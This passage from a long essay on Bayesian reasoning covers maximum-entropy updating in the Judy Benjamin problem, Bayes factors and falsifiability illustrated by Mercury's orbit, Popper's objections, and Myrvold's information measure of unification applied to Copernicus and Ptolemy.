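In their version, the officer's beliefs consist of four probabilities, one for each area, and Judy initially regards every set of four as equally likely. With this prior, the officer's probability for Blue is independent of the officer's conditional probability for the Red headquarters area given Red. Learning the conditional probability therefore gives Judy no information about the officer's probability for Blue, and her expectation of it remains 1/2. Judy also trusts the officer, which means that her own probability for each area is her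 expectation of the officer's. Her probability for Blue therefore stays at 1/2 for every value of q, as most people thought it should.

The result holds even at q = 1. Since no officer could announce an infinitely precise number, Grove and Halpern read the report as placing the conditional probability within a small margin of 1, and they deny that this is equivalent to "you are not in the Red second company area". The difference matters in their model. If the officer had instead said that the probability of the Red second company area was practically zero, conditioning on that statement would raise the probability of Blue to 2/3. The conditional report allows that area a small fraction of whatever probability the officer gives to Red, so conditioning on it favours officers who think Red probable, whereas conditioning on the direct report does not. In the limit, both reports describe the same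 event of probability zero, so this is another case of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox.

Grove and Halpern say the assumptions behind their result are reasonable but not the only possible ones. For example, there is no unique uniform prior over the officer's beliefs. They also assume that the officer could send only messages of the form "if you are in Red territory, the probability is q". If the officer might have said something else, the choice of topic could be informative. For instance, if the officer mentions Red territory only when Judy is probably there, the message gives her a reason to lower the probability of Blue.

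Suppose Judy conditions on having received the message, without modelling the officer's beliefs. To end up with odds of 3 to 1 within Red, she must think the message three times as probable if she is in the Red headquarters area as if she is in the Red second company area, say 0.03 and 0.01. The result then depends on a missing quantity, the probability of the message if she is in Blue territory.

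| Probability of the message in Blue territory | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0228 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probability of Blue | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.533 | 0.600 |

Every column satisfies the constraint. Blue stays at 1/2 if the message's probability there is the average of its probabilities in the two Red areas. The maximum entropy answer requires the message's probability in Blue to be higher than that average, and the same is true of every other report except 1/2. But in each area, the probabilities of all the messages the officer might send must add up to 1, so the averages also add up to 1. The higher probabilities that maximum entropy requires in Blue would therefore add up to more than 1, unless the officer was certain to report 1/2. So maximum entropy could be right about this message but not about all the messages Judy might have received.

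Grünwald and Halpern credit Seidenfeld with a general theorem to this effect, which strengthens Friedman and Shimony's result about averages. They extend it to simpler messages that give the probabilities of two overlapping events. Except in special cases where Jeffrey's rule would suffice, maximum entropy can't agree with conditioning in the sophisticated space for both of two such messages. They make an exception for observed averages of large samples, which they say account for many of the principle's successful applications.

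### Defences of the maximum entropy answer

Caticha's reply about information that nobody supplied also applies here. If Judy knows that the report has no bearing on whether she is in Blue territory, she can add the constraint that Blue has probability 1/2. Maximum entropy then gives the popular answer. Douven and Romeijn (2011), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, reach that answer with Jeffrey's rule, giving Blue and the two Red areas the new probabilities 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8. They also show that minimising relative entropy with the two distributions swapped (η = −1) gives the same answer without the extra constraint. Setting η = 1 gives Blue a probability of 0.556, so Judy's answer depends on the value of η, which Shore and Johnson's axioms left open.

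Douven and Romeijn also reject Williams's limiting case, with an everyday example. Sarah and Marian plan to have drinks at a hotel at sunset. Sarah thinks it might rain, but that they could sit inside if it does. Marian finds out that a wedding party will occupy the inside area if it rains, and tells Sarah that if it rains, they can't have their drinks there. If Sarah conditioned on "it won't rain, or we won't have drinks there", rain would become less probable, but the news about the wedding gives her no reason to think rain is less likely.

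Learning other conditionals can change the probability of the if-clause. Kate suspects that Henry robbed a jeweller, but strongly doubts that he could shoot anyone. When an inspector tells her that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he also shot him, she reasonably becomes less confident that Henry was the robber. Douven and Romeijn conclude that choosing the right updating rule in a given case may be an art. Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019) disagree in *Learning From Conditionals*, arguing that widely accepted Bayesian norms are enough to single out one procedure for learning a conditional.

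In *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, Vasudevan (2020) directly defends the maximum entropy answer, despite having earlier criticised it with Gaifman. On this account, Judy shows "epistemic charity" towards the officer by assuming that the report leaves out no relevant information, rather than trying to be as uncertain as possible. Yu notes that Vasudevan supports the answer by conditioning in a larger space, much as Skyrms did for averages.

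An example with many patrols shows how such a space can produce 0.533. Suppose the army drops a large number of patrols at random over the four areas, and Judy learns that exactly three quarters of those that landed in Red territory are in the headquarters area. The probability that k patrols split this way by chance is roughly exp(−0.131k), so the split is more likely when fewer patrols landed in Red. As the total number of patrols grows, the share in Blue territory approaches 0.533. If Judy's patrol is picked at random from all of them, her probability of being in Blue territory approaches 0.533 too.

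The maximum entropy answer is correct in this story, but Judy has to know that the drop was random and treat the uneven split as a fluke. An officer who had studied her description of the terrain could give the same figure of 3/4 for different reasons. Charity is also hard to justify when the radio failed before the officer could add anything. In *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, McCutcheon (2019) analyses Vasudevan's example alongside a new one that favours Douven and Romeijn's swapped measure, and reaches a different account of what the maximum entropy answer assumes.

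### What the constraint leaves out

Maximum entropy can sometimes help with the missing information. Suppose the player on the game show knows the host's rules but not how the host chooses when both doors hide goats. The highest-entropy joint distribution that respects the rules and gives each door a probability of 1/3 makes that choice random, and conditioning then gives the standard answer. Similarly, if Judy knows that the officer always names one Red area where she isn't, maximizing entropy over areas and messages together leaves the probability of Blue at 1/2. Applying maximum entropy directly to the constraint that she isn't in the Red second company area raises it to 2/3.

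The constraint is the same in both of Judy's calculations, so it can't determine which one is right. That depends on how the information reached her, and deriving an updating rule from constraints alone assumes that this doesn't matter. To apply Bayes' rule, Judy also needs to know how the information reached her, because she has to assign a probability to the message. Grünwald and Halpern point out that she would almost certainly not have had a suitable probability space in mind before she called, and couldn't have known what form it should take until she heard the reply.

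## Mercury's orbit: falsifiability as a result of Bayesian comparison

A theory that rules out some results assigns more probability to the rest, so Bayesian comparison tends to favour falsifiable theories when their predictions come true.

Suppose an experiment has ten possible results. A rigid theory gives probability 0.91 to result 1 and 0.01 to each of the others, while a flexible theory gives 0.1 to all ten. If result 1 occurs, the Bayes factor is 0.91/0.1, or 9.1, in favour of the rigid theory. Any other result favours the flexible theory by 0.1/0.01, or 10. Over many trials, the combined Bayes factor favours the rigid theory if result 1 occurs more than about 51% of the time. Bayes factors don't depend on the theories' priors, so the evidence can favour the rigid theory even if its prior is no higher.

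*Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (Jefferys and Berger, 1992) gives an example from the days of printed mathematical tables. A compiler works out 1,000 sines to five decimal places and rounds them to four. About 100 of the entries end in a 5, and the compiler rounds each of these up or down at random. If a competitor's table has the same pattern of roundings, the probability of that pattern is 1 under the hypothesis of copying, but 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30), under the hypothesis of independent calculation, because every other pattern was equally likely.

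Statisticians call this effect an automatic Ockham's razor, after the maxim that one should prefer the simpler of two adequate explanations. *It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026) traces the idea's history. In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed applying the razor by giving simpler laws higher priors. Jaynes in 1979, and Smith and Spiegelhalter in 1980, pointed out that the Bayes factor already penalises flexible theories, even when the priors are equal.

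### The unexplained motion of Mercury

Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the sun, shifts slightly on every circuit. Seen from Earth, it advances by 5,599 arc-seconds (1/3,600 of a degree each) a century. The slow wobble of the Earth's axis accounts for 5,025 arc-seconds and the pull of the other planets for 531, which leaves 43.

Nineteenth-century astronomers suggested that the advance of Mercury's perihelion might be caused by an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit, by rings of matter around the sun, or by a slight flattening of the sun. In 1895 Simon Newcomb suggested that the exponent in Newton's law of gravitation might not be exactly 2. Each proposal contained a quantity that its supporters could adjust to fit the observations. Einstein's general theory of relativity, announced in 1915, gave a figure for the advance that depended only on known constants.

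Jefferys and Berger imagine a Bayesian weighing the evidence in the early 1920s. They take their numbers from a 1921 paper by Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer at Columbia University who rejected relativity and still believed in the rings. Poor gave the unexplained advance as 41.6 ± 1.4 arc-seconds and Einstein's prediction as 42.9. Jefferys and Berger interpret the 1.4 as a "probable error", a margin that covers half of all errors, which makes the standard deviation about 2.0. If relativity is correct and the errors are normally distributed, the probability density of Poor's measurement is

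exp(−(41.6 − 42.9)²/(2 × 2.0²)) / (2.0 √(2π)) = 0.16.

The rival is a "fudged Newtonian" theory with one adjustable constant, and it needs a distribution over the advances it could have produced. Jefferys and Berger centre this distribution on zero, because Newton's theory had worked well without adjustment. They set its standard deviation at 50, because an effect as large as 100 arc-seconds would have disturbed the orbits of Venus, the Earth and Mars enough for astronomers to notice. Measurement error increases the standard deviation to 50.04, and the density of Poor's measurement is then

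exp(−41.6²/(2 × 50.04²)) / (50.04 √(2π)) = 0.0056.

The Bayes factor is 28.6 in favour of relativity. Someone who began with even odds would now give relativity a probability of 0.97, while a sceptic who began at 0.01 would give it 0.22.

The rival loses because of its flexibility, even though it can fit the data better than relativity. If its supporters set the constant to produce exactly 41.6, the density rises to 0.199, compared with relativity's 0.16. Fowlie separates fit from flexibility by dividing a theory's average likelihood by its best likelihood. The result, called the Occam factor, is 1 for relativity, which has nothing to adjust, and about 1/35 for the rival. So the rival gains a factor of 1.24 from its better fit but loses a factor of 35 from its flexibility.

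Relativity could easily have lost this comparison. Any measurement below 37.6 or above 48.3 would have favoured the rival. If the rival were true, there was only about a 6% chance of a measurement between those limits. A measurement of 30 would have favoured the rival by about 36 million to 1.

### How much depends on the rival's spread

The standard deviation of 50 is the least certain number in the calculation. The table shows the Bayes factor for other values.

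| Rival's standard deviation (arc-seconds) | 10 | 20 | 41.6 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor for relativity | 17,000 | 69 | 27.8 | 28.6 | 44 | 83 | 405 |

If the spread is narrow, the rival in effect predicts almost no anomaly, which fits the observed 41.6 poorly, and if it is wide, most of the rival's probability goes to advances that nobody observed. The Bayes factor therefore favors relativity by at least 27.76, whatever the standard deviation. Jefferys and Berger also prove that the factor is at least 15 for any distribution that is symmetric about zero and falls off on both sides. A flat distribution from −46 to 46 comes close to that limit.

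The assumption that the distribution is centred on zero matters more. If the rival's supporters had reason to expect an advance between 30 and 50 arc-seconds, with every value equally likely, the Bayes factor would be only 3.2. If their theory had implied exactly 41.6 arc-seconds, the factor would be 0.81, slightly in the rival's favour. Jefferys and Berger insist that the distribution describe what the rival predicted before anyone saw the data. That is the right rule, but astronomers had known about Mercury's anomaly for decades, so applying it means imagining what people unaware of the anomaly would have predicted.

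Bayesian comparison depends on how widely a theory spreads its predictions, and the number of parameters is a poor guide to that. Fowlie shows this with an object in free fall, comparing the quadratic law with a cubic law that has one more constant. When the prior for the extra constant has a standard deviation of 50 m/s³, four measurements favour the quadratic law by a factor of about 120. The third measurement alone contributes a factor of 18, because two measurements roughly determine the quadratic law's two constants but leave the cubic law's three undetermined. If the prior confines the extra constant to values very close to zero, the Bayes factor is about 1, even though the cubic law still has the extra constant. A wide prior suits someone studying a fluttering sheet of paper, while a narrow one suits someone looking for a slow drift in the strength of gravity.

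### Whether scientists can stop requiring falsifiability

Nemenman wrote in response to a dispute about inflationary cosmology, a theory of the early universe. Critics had complained that some versions could accommodate both positive and negative results from the BICEP2 experiment. Nemenman wanted physicists to settle such disputes by calculation. Nemenman argues that a theory compatible with every possible data set gives each one the same probability, 1 divided by the number of possible data sets. That number grows with every experiment, and so does the advantage of a falsifiable theory that fits the data. For example, the theory of evolution rules out fossil rabbits in Precambrian rocks, so the fossil record favours it over creationism without anyone first having to declare creationism unscientific.

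Dice illustrate this argument. Bayesian Spectacles' *Ockham's Razor with Polyhedral Dice* compares dice with 6, 12 and 60 sides. A roll of 5 favours the six-sided die over the 60-sided one by a factor of 10, and a roll of 7 would rule out the six-sided die.

However, a theory can be unfalsifiable without spreading its probability evenly. The rigid theory in the ten-result experiment gives every result a probability of at least 0.01, so strictly speaking it forbids nothing. A theory that forbids result 10 and gives 1/9 to each of the others is falsifiable, but when result 1 occurs, the Bayes factor favours the rigid theory by 8.2 to 1. Likewise, in Jefferys and Berger's calculation, relativity combined with normal measurement errors forbids no measurement, because a normal distribution gives some density to every value. The Bayes factor favours sharp, correct prediction, which often goes with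 falsifiability but isn't the same thing.

The advantage also grows more slowly if data can fix the flexible theory's constant. In the ten-result experiment, the flexible theory's predictions never change with the data, so every hit multiplies the odds by 9.1. For Mercury, a single measurement of exactly 42.9 arc-seconds would favour relativity by a factor of 36, but 100 independent measurements averaging 42.9 would raise this only to 361. After the first few measurements, the flexible theory's constant is close to the right value and its predictions are nearly as good as relativity's. The Bayes factor then grows with the square root of the number of measurements.

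Someone can also avoid the penalty by making the theory specific after seeing the evidence. A creationist could propose that a creator made the fossils exactly as we find them, which gives the fossil record a probability of 1. The Bayes factor then favours this version over evolution. To reject it, a Bayesian has to give it a tiny prior because it is one of an enormous number of equally arbitrary versions. The penalty then comes from the prior, not from the likelihoods.

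Arbital's *Bayesian view of scientific virtues* recommends that everyone state their probabilities before the result is known. In its example, a man named Thag believes that rocks do what they want. When a rock falls, Thag says his theory gave falling a probability of 1. When asked for his probabilities before the next drop, he gives 1 to falling and 1 to rising, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 1.

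Nemenman acknowledges that the necessary probabilities are hard to calculate, and that an unfalsifiable theory could still win if its prior odds were extremely high. He also admits the "uncomfortable possibility" that the method could reject a true theory because it is unfalsifiable.

### Alamino on passing tests

Alamino's 2010 paper defines a scientific theory as a falsifiable one, so falsifiability is a requirement rather than a result of Bayesian comparison. The paper calls a theory falsifiable if more data remain to be collected and the theory assigns zero probability to at least one possible data set. It defines the scientific method as a process that produces scientific theories and ranks them, and it uses Bayes' theorem for the ranking. Maximum entropy has only a small role, as a way of choosing priors. The case for Bayesian inference comes from Cox's axioms, a set of conditions for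 consistent reasoning about plausibility.

The 2019 paper, which does cite maximum entropy as the source of Bayes' rule, proves something about falsifiable hypotheses. Suppose that a hypothesis H forbids one result of an experiment, and that this result has some chance of occurring if H is false. Let β be the probability of passing the test if H is false, so that β is less than 1. If H passes, Bayes' rule gives

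P_new(H) = P(H) / (P(H) + β(1 − P(H))).

The denominator is less than 1, so the probability of H goes up. After t passed tests, β^t replaces β in the formula. As t grows, β^t shrinks toward zero and the probability of H approaches 1. Alamino calls such a hypothesis "asymptotically provable".

With a prior of 0.2 and β equal to 0.5, passing the first test raises the probability of H to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or 0.333, and passing ten raises it to 0.996. But this assumes β stays the same from test to test. "H is false" covers many rival hypotheses, and β is an average over all of them, weighted by their current probabilities. Rivals that fail tests lose weight, so the average shifts towards those that pass.

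Suppose one rival, with a prior of 0.3, predicts the same results as H, and the remaining hypotheses, with a combined prior of 0.5, each assign a probability of 0.2 to H passing any test. At the start, β is (0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5, as before. It rises to 0.8 after one pass and 0.95 after two.

| Tests passed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of H, β fixed at 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0.996 |
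| Probability of H, one rival with the same predictions | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.385 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The probability of H now levels off at 0.4, because H and its surviving rival keep their original odds of 2 to 3. Both of Alamino's conditions for falsifiability hold throughout, and every passed test still raises the probability of H, but the limit is no longer 1. In general, the limit is the prior of H divided by the combined prior of H and all the rivals that predict the same results.

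Such rivals are easy to invent. One is that H holds until next year and then fails. Alamino grants that calculating the exact probability of H requires knowing all the alternatives, but treats the limit of 1 as secure, even though it also depends on the alternatives.

### What entropy contributes

Jefferys and Berger's calculation, like Nemenman's argument, doesn't use the maximum entropy principle. A physicist can calculate a Bayes factor without any rule for changing beliefs, and needs Bayes' rule only to adopt the resulting odds. Maximum entropy can supply that rule, but so can the other routes described earlier.

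The maximum entropy principle might have helped to justify the shape of the rival theory's distribution, since the normal distribution that Jefferys and Berger chose has the highest entropy of all distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 50. But the figure of 50 came from what astronomers knew about the other planets, and Jefferys and Berger's lower bound of 15 shows that the evidence would still have favoured relativity with a different symmetric shape.

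Fowlie reports that the logarithm of a theory's average likelihood equals the posterior average of its log-likelihood minus the relative entropy of the posterior to the prior. For the fudged Newtonian theory, these two terms are −2.11 and 3.07 nats, so the logarithm is −5.18 and the average likelihood is 0.0056. The 3.07 nats measure how much the data changed beliefs about the adjustable constant. Relativity has no such constant, so its relative entropy is zero. This identity helps explain the penalty, but it holds in every calculation of this kind and does not involve minimising entropy.

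### Popper's objections

Popper had reasons to reject a Bayesian version of falsifiability, one being that bold theories are improbable. "All heavenly bodies move in circles" rules out more than "all planets move in ellipses". Since planets are heavenly bodies and circles are ellipses, the first statement implies the second, so it can't be more probable. In *Against Indifference*, a thesis on Popper's use of probability, Mullins (2014) quotes Popper's conclusion that scientists must choose between high probability and high informative content.

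Bayesians can answer that they compare rival theories, and relativity doesn't imply the fudged Newtonian theory. Where one law is a special case of another, they compare it with the other cases of the more general law. For example, the quadratic law of free fall is the cubic law with its extra constant set to zero. Fowlie's calculation favours the quadratic law by a factor of 120 over a cubic law whose constant is almost certainly not zero.

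They can add that a bold prediction that comes true raises a theory's probability more than a safe one. By Alamino's formula, a hypothesis with a prior of 0.2 rises only to 0.217 if it passes a test that it had a 90% chance of passing even if false. If that chance was 1%, it rises to 0.962.

These replies explain why scientists should test bold theories, but they don't show that high probability is a sensible goal. Someone who wanted only probable beliefs would believe as little as possible. Popper was right that a preference for informative theories can't come from seeking high probability.

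Popper's more radical objection is that universal laws have a probability of zero. He argued for this in an appendix to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the 1959 translation of his 1934 book. If he was right, Bayes' rule can never raise the probability of any such law. As Bruce Langtry presents it, the argument assumes that each instance has the same probability p, less than 1, of obeying the law, and that the instances are independent. The probability that the first n instances all obey the law is then p^n, which approaches zero as n grows. Since the law covers infinitely many instances, its probability is zero.

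Langtry says one might have expected Popper to question the premise of independence. If the instances are independent, even a million successes don't change the probability of the next one, so assuming independence rules out learning from experience from the start. Suppose instead that a person gives the law a probability of 0.2 and treats each instance as a fair coin toss if the law is false. The probability that the first n instances obey the law is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5^n, which never falls below 0.2. The first row of the table above gives the probabilities of the law. After three successes, the law has probability 0.667 and the next success has probability 0.833.

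Giving up independence isn't enough to avoid Popper's conclusion. Someone who considers every long-run frequency of success equally likely gives n successes in a row a probability of 1/(n + 1), which also shrinks to zero as n grows. A Bayesian must give the law itself a positive prior, which the axioms of probability permit but do not require. Holm (2013), in *Non-zero probabilities for universal generalizations*, constructs a rule that assigns such priors within the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, even for infinitely many individuals.

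Popper's second argument starts from the fact that infinitely many incompatible laws fit any finite set of observations. If they all have the same probability, it must be zero. But they could have unequal probabilities, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which are all positive and add up to 1. A ranking of laws by simplicity, like the one Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed, could determine which law gets which probability. Mullins argues that both proofs rest on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. According to Mullins, there is no more reason to adopt equal probabilities before any experience than to adopt any others. This objection removes the support for Popper's value of zero without supporting any other value.

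Maximum entropy makes the difficulty worse. With no constraints, it makes successes and failures independent, as it did for Hobson's rolls of a die, and gives each a probability of 1/2. These premises lead to Popper's zero probability for laws. Maximum entropy can therefore supply Bayes' rule, but a preference for falsifiable theories also requires priors for laws, which have to come from elsewhere.

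A further objection is that Popper meant falsifiability to separate science from everything else. He complained that Freud's and Adler's psychological theories could explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who drowns trying to save one. A physicist can check whether a theory rules anything out before collecting data and without a rival theory, but calculating a Bayes factor requires both data and a rival.

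Nemenman would reply that science can do without the boundary. But a theory that can fit any behaviour after the event often comes with no probabilities, and then there is no Bayes factor to calculate. Treating it as if it gave every outcome the same probability is a charitable reading. So Bayesian comparison has its own requirement, that a theory must give a probability for each possible result. This differs from Popper's requirement, because the flexible theory in the ten-result experiment meets it while ruling nothing out.

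Astronomy also provides an argument for the Bayesian side. In the 1840s Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted, and by 1859 Urbain Le Verrier had found that Mercury wasn't either. Arbital points out that the two failures are alike as far as logic alone is concerned. But astronomers kept Newton's theory after the first, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where Le Verrier had calculated an unseen planet must be. They also looked for an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but never found it. The Bayesian explanation is that no better theory of Uranus's motion was available, whereas relativity eventually gave Mercury's motion a much higher probability than Newton's theory did. Popper could rightly respond that Neptune was itself a risky prediction, but that doesn't tell a scientist whether to abandon a theory or look for another planet when a prediction fails.

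### Popper's dimension and the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension

Popper also wanted to measure how falsifiable a theory is. He defined a theory's dimension as the largest number d such that no set of d observations can refute it. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics behind much of machine learning, has a measure that looks very similar. *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* (Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik, 2009) compares the two.

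Suppose someone plots a group of people by height and weight, labels each point as a man or a woman, and claims that a straight line separates the two. Any two points are compatible with the claim. Three points on a line, labelled man, woman, man, refute it, so its Popper dimension is 2. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set of points that straight lines can separate correctly whichever way they are labelled. Lines can do this for three points that form a triangle but not for any set of four, so the VC dimension is 3.

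Popper's dimension is the number of observations that a theory is certain to survive if an opponent chooses what to measure, while the VC dimension is the number it can survive if a supporter chooses. *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) motivates the VC dimension this way, with a strategic proponent who presents evidence to a sceptic. The two measures can differ widely. If we add waist size and other measurements and separate the groups with a flat surface in d dimensions, the VC dimension rises to d + 1, but the Popper dimension stays at 2 because three points on a line can still refute the theory.

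Popper didn't always apply his own definition of dimension correctly. He gave the theory that planets move in ellipses a dimension of 5, apparently by counting adjustable parameters. But an ellipse can't pass through three points in a straight line, so the correct figure is 2, or 3 if measurements are imprecise. He also regarded sine curves as simple, whereas Corfield and colleagues use them to warn against counting parameters. The rule "label x by the sign of sin(bx)" has one parameter, b, yet its VC dimension is infinite. Their claim that it can match any labelling of any finite set of points is slightly too strong, because no value of b gives the labels plus, plus, minus, plus to the points 1, 2, 3 and 4. Four well-chosen points can therefore refute the rule, even though there are sets of points, as large as you like, for which it can match every labelling.

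The two measures also serve different purposes. A finite VC dimension guarantees that a rule which fits a large sample will probably be accurate on new cases from the same source as the sample. Popper's scientist looks for the cases most likely to refute a theory, which Corfield and colleagues describe as active learning, in contrast to learning from whatever data arrive. They think Popper needed something like the guarantee because he had no explanation for why we should trust well-tested theories, as everyone does when astronomers predict an eclipse.

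The guarantee requires no prior, so it supports a preference for less flexible theories that doesn't depend on Bayes' rule. It also differs from Bayesian comparison for some theories. Confining the cubic law's extra constant to a narrow range around zero removes almost all of the Bayesian penalty, but the VC dimension depends only on which values of a constant the theory allows, not on how probable they are.

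## Copernicus and Ptolemy: unification as a result of Bayesian comparison

In Mercury's case, the rival theories differed in how much they left adjustable. The choice between Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy, from the second century, and Copernicus's Sun-centred astronomy of 1543 depends on whether a theory's adjustable quantities are related to one another. The two systems predicted the planets' positions about equally well. The historian Thomas Kuhn, whom Myrvold quotes, wrote that each needed more than thirty circles, so neither was much simpler, and that the initial choice between them "could only be a matter of taste". Myrvold argues that the planets' observed positions still favoured Copernicus.

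### The planets' link with the Sun

Seen from Earth, a planet usually moves in one direction against the stars, but now and then it stops, moves backwards for a while and resumes its course. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn do this only when they are near the point opposite the Sun in the sky. Mars takes 1.88 years to go round the sky, and it moves backwards every 2.14 years.

In Ptolemy's system, a planet moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels round a larger circle about the Earth. The planet appears to go backwards when its motion on the epicycle outpaces the opposite motion of the centre. For Mars, the speed of the centre sets the 1.88 years it takes to go round the sky, and the speed on the epicycle sets the 2.14 years between its backward motions. Nothing in the geometry connects these two speeds, and Mars could have gone backwards several times as often if it moved faster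 on its epicycle. Yet to fit the observations, Ptolemy had to keep the line from the epicycle's centre to the planet parallel to the line from the Earth to the Sun for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. For Venus and Mercury, he had to make the epicycle's centre move round the Earth with the Sun. Astronomers noticed this pattern, and in the fifteenth century Georg Peurbach called the Sun "the common mirror and measure" of the planets' motions.

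Copernicus replaced these Sun-following motions with a single one, the Earth's. Mars seems to go backwards when the Earth, on a faster inner orbit, overtakes it. Each year the Earth completes one circuit and Mars completes 1/1.88 of one, so the Earth gains 0.468 of a circuit a year and overtakes Mars every 1/0.468, or 2.14, years. The same calculation gives 1.09 years for Jupiter and 1.04 for Saturn. Once astronomers know how long each planet takes to go round, they have nothing left to adjust to make these intervals fit.

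The same relations hold in the system Tycho Brahe proposed later in the sixteenth century, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth. Myrvold's argument therefore supports Copernicus and Tycho equally against Ptolemy, so it can't show that the Earth moves.

### How a link adds support

Let e₁ and e₂ be statements of two phenomena, h a theory, and P the probabilities that a person holds before learning either phenomenon. Myrvold measures the information that the phenomena give about each other by

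I(e₁, e₂) = log₂ [P(e₁ & e₂) / (P(e₁) P(e₂))].

This is zero if the phenomena are independent, and it is 1 bit if they are twice as likely to occur together as they would be if independent. Write I(e₁, e₂|h) for the same quantity with every probability conditional on h. The degree to which h unifies the phenomena is the difference that h makes:

U(e₁, e₂; h) = I(e₁, e₂|h) − I(e₁, e₂).

The support that evidence e gives to h is S(h; e) = log₂ [P(h|e)/P(h)], the number of times that the probability of h doubles. By Bayes' theorem this equals log₂ [P(e|h)/P(e)]. For the two phenomena together, the definition of I gives

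P(e₁ & e₂|h) = P(e₁|h) P(e₂|h) × 2^(I(e₁, e₂|h)),

P(e₁ & e₂) = P(e₁) P(e₂) × 2^(I(e₁, e₂)).

Dividing the first line by the second and taking logarithms gives Myrvold's result:

S(h; e₁ & e₂) = S(h; e₁) + S(h; e₂) + U(e₁, e₂; h).

The derivation works for any prior, and the result extends to three or more phenomena.

Suppose two dials each show a digit from 0 to 9. Under theory A, a hidden connection makes them show the same digit, while under theory B they are independent. Under both theories, each dial is equally likely to show any digit. Both dials turn out to show 7. Each reading alone had probability 1/10 under either theory, so neither favours A. But the two readings together had probability 1/10 under A and 1/100 under B, a Bayes factor of 10 in favour of A. If A and B began with even odds, A now has probability 10/11.

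In Myrvold's terms, each reading alone gives A zero bits of support. I(e₁, e₂|A) is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and I(e₁, e₂) is log₂ (0.055/0.01), or 2.46 bits. A's total support is the difference, 0.86 bits. B loses 2.46 bits, so the gap between the theories is 3.32 bits, which is the same factor of 10 expressed in bits. A gained this advantage through a risky prediction, since any disagreement between the dials would have refuted it.

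Blanchard (2018), in *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification*, discusses a real case with the same structure. In 1979 astronomers found two images of quasars (very bright, distant objects) with identical spectra. Some suggested that there was only one quasar and that the gravity of a massive object between it and Earth had bent its light into two images. This suggestion didn't predict either spectrum, but it made a match almost certain, whereas a match between two separate quasars would have been an extraordinary coincidence. Later observations revealed the galaxies that bend the light.

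Newton's argument for the law of gravity also links two phenomena. Suppose that a single force, proportional to r^λ at distance r from the Sun, acts on every planet. Newton showed that if a nearly circular orbit advances by p degrees on each revolution, then

λ = 1/(1 + p/360)² − 3.

The planets' orbits hardly advance, which makes λ equal to −2. Their periods must then grow as the 3/2 power of their distances, as Kepler had found. If the orbits had advanced by 10 degrees per revolution, λ would be −2.053 and the power would be 1.527. One planet's orbit therefore carries information about how all the periods relate to the distances, though it would carry little or none if each planet had its own force. Newcomb used the same relation in his proposal about Mercury. An advance of 43 arc-seconds a century corresponds to a λ of about −2.00000016, and under a single force law the other planets would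 have the same λ.

### A rival that includes the link

The comparison so far has used a loose version of Ptolemy's system, in which the epicycles can have any speed. Ptolemy's published system tied their motion to the Sun's. With that rule, the 1.88 years and the 2.14 years determine each other as they do in Copernicus's system, so the evidence supports both systems equally.

For the dials, the corresponding theory is that they are independent but happen to agree. This theory is a special case of B and has a tenth of B's prior.

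| | A: connected | B: independent | Special case of B: independent, happen to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a 7 on the first dial | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of a 7 on both dials | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Posterior after a 7 on both dials | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.091 |

The readings nearly double the probabilities of A and of the lucky agreement but leave the odds between them at 10 to 1. Myrvold replies to Ptolemy's defenders in the same way. The published system is more specific than the loose one, so its prior can't be higher, and it should be much lower because nobody would have expected the link before seeing the data. If the loose system and Copernicus's have about the same prior, Ptolemy's published system is much less probable than Copernicus's both before and after the data.

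The reply also limits how much evidence further planets can add. Suppose that Mars, Jupiter and Saturn could each have had ten different intervals between backward motions. Three matches would then favour Copernicus over fully independent epicycles by 1,000 to 1. But if a follower of Ptolemy gives a 1% chance to all the epicycles keeping step with the Sun, the three matches have a probability of about 0.011, and the Bayes factor is only 91. The factor cannot exceed 100, however many planets match.

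Ptolemy would not have given the two systems equal prior probabilities, because he thought a turning Earth would leave clouds and thrown objects behind. If an astronomer gave Copernicus's system a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 for such reasons, a Bayes factor of 91 would raise it to about 1 in 110. Tycho's system avoids this difficulty because its Earth is stationary.

Another question is why the link should lower Ptolemy's prior and not Copernicus's. If an astronomer begins with the broad hypothesis that each planet's apparent motion combines two circles, both systems are special cases in which one of the circles matches the Sun's motion. Myrvold can answer that in Copernicus's system the match follows from placing the Sun at the centre, so it isn't an extra condition. That is a good reason to treat the two systems differently, but it is a judgement about priors, and Myrvold openly relies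 on readers' judgements about which priors are reasonable.

### Information or a common origin

The philosopher Marc Lange objected in 2004 that Myrvold's measure misses what matters about unification, which is tracing phenomena to a common source. One of his examples was Einstein's 1905 hypothesis that light comes in discrete quanta. A rival hypothesis is that light isn't quantised but, by coincidence, always behaves as if it were. Both hypotheses make the phenomena equally informative about one another, yet Lange thought that the phenomena supported Einstein's more.

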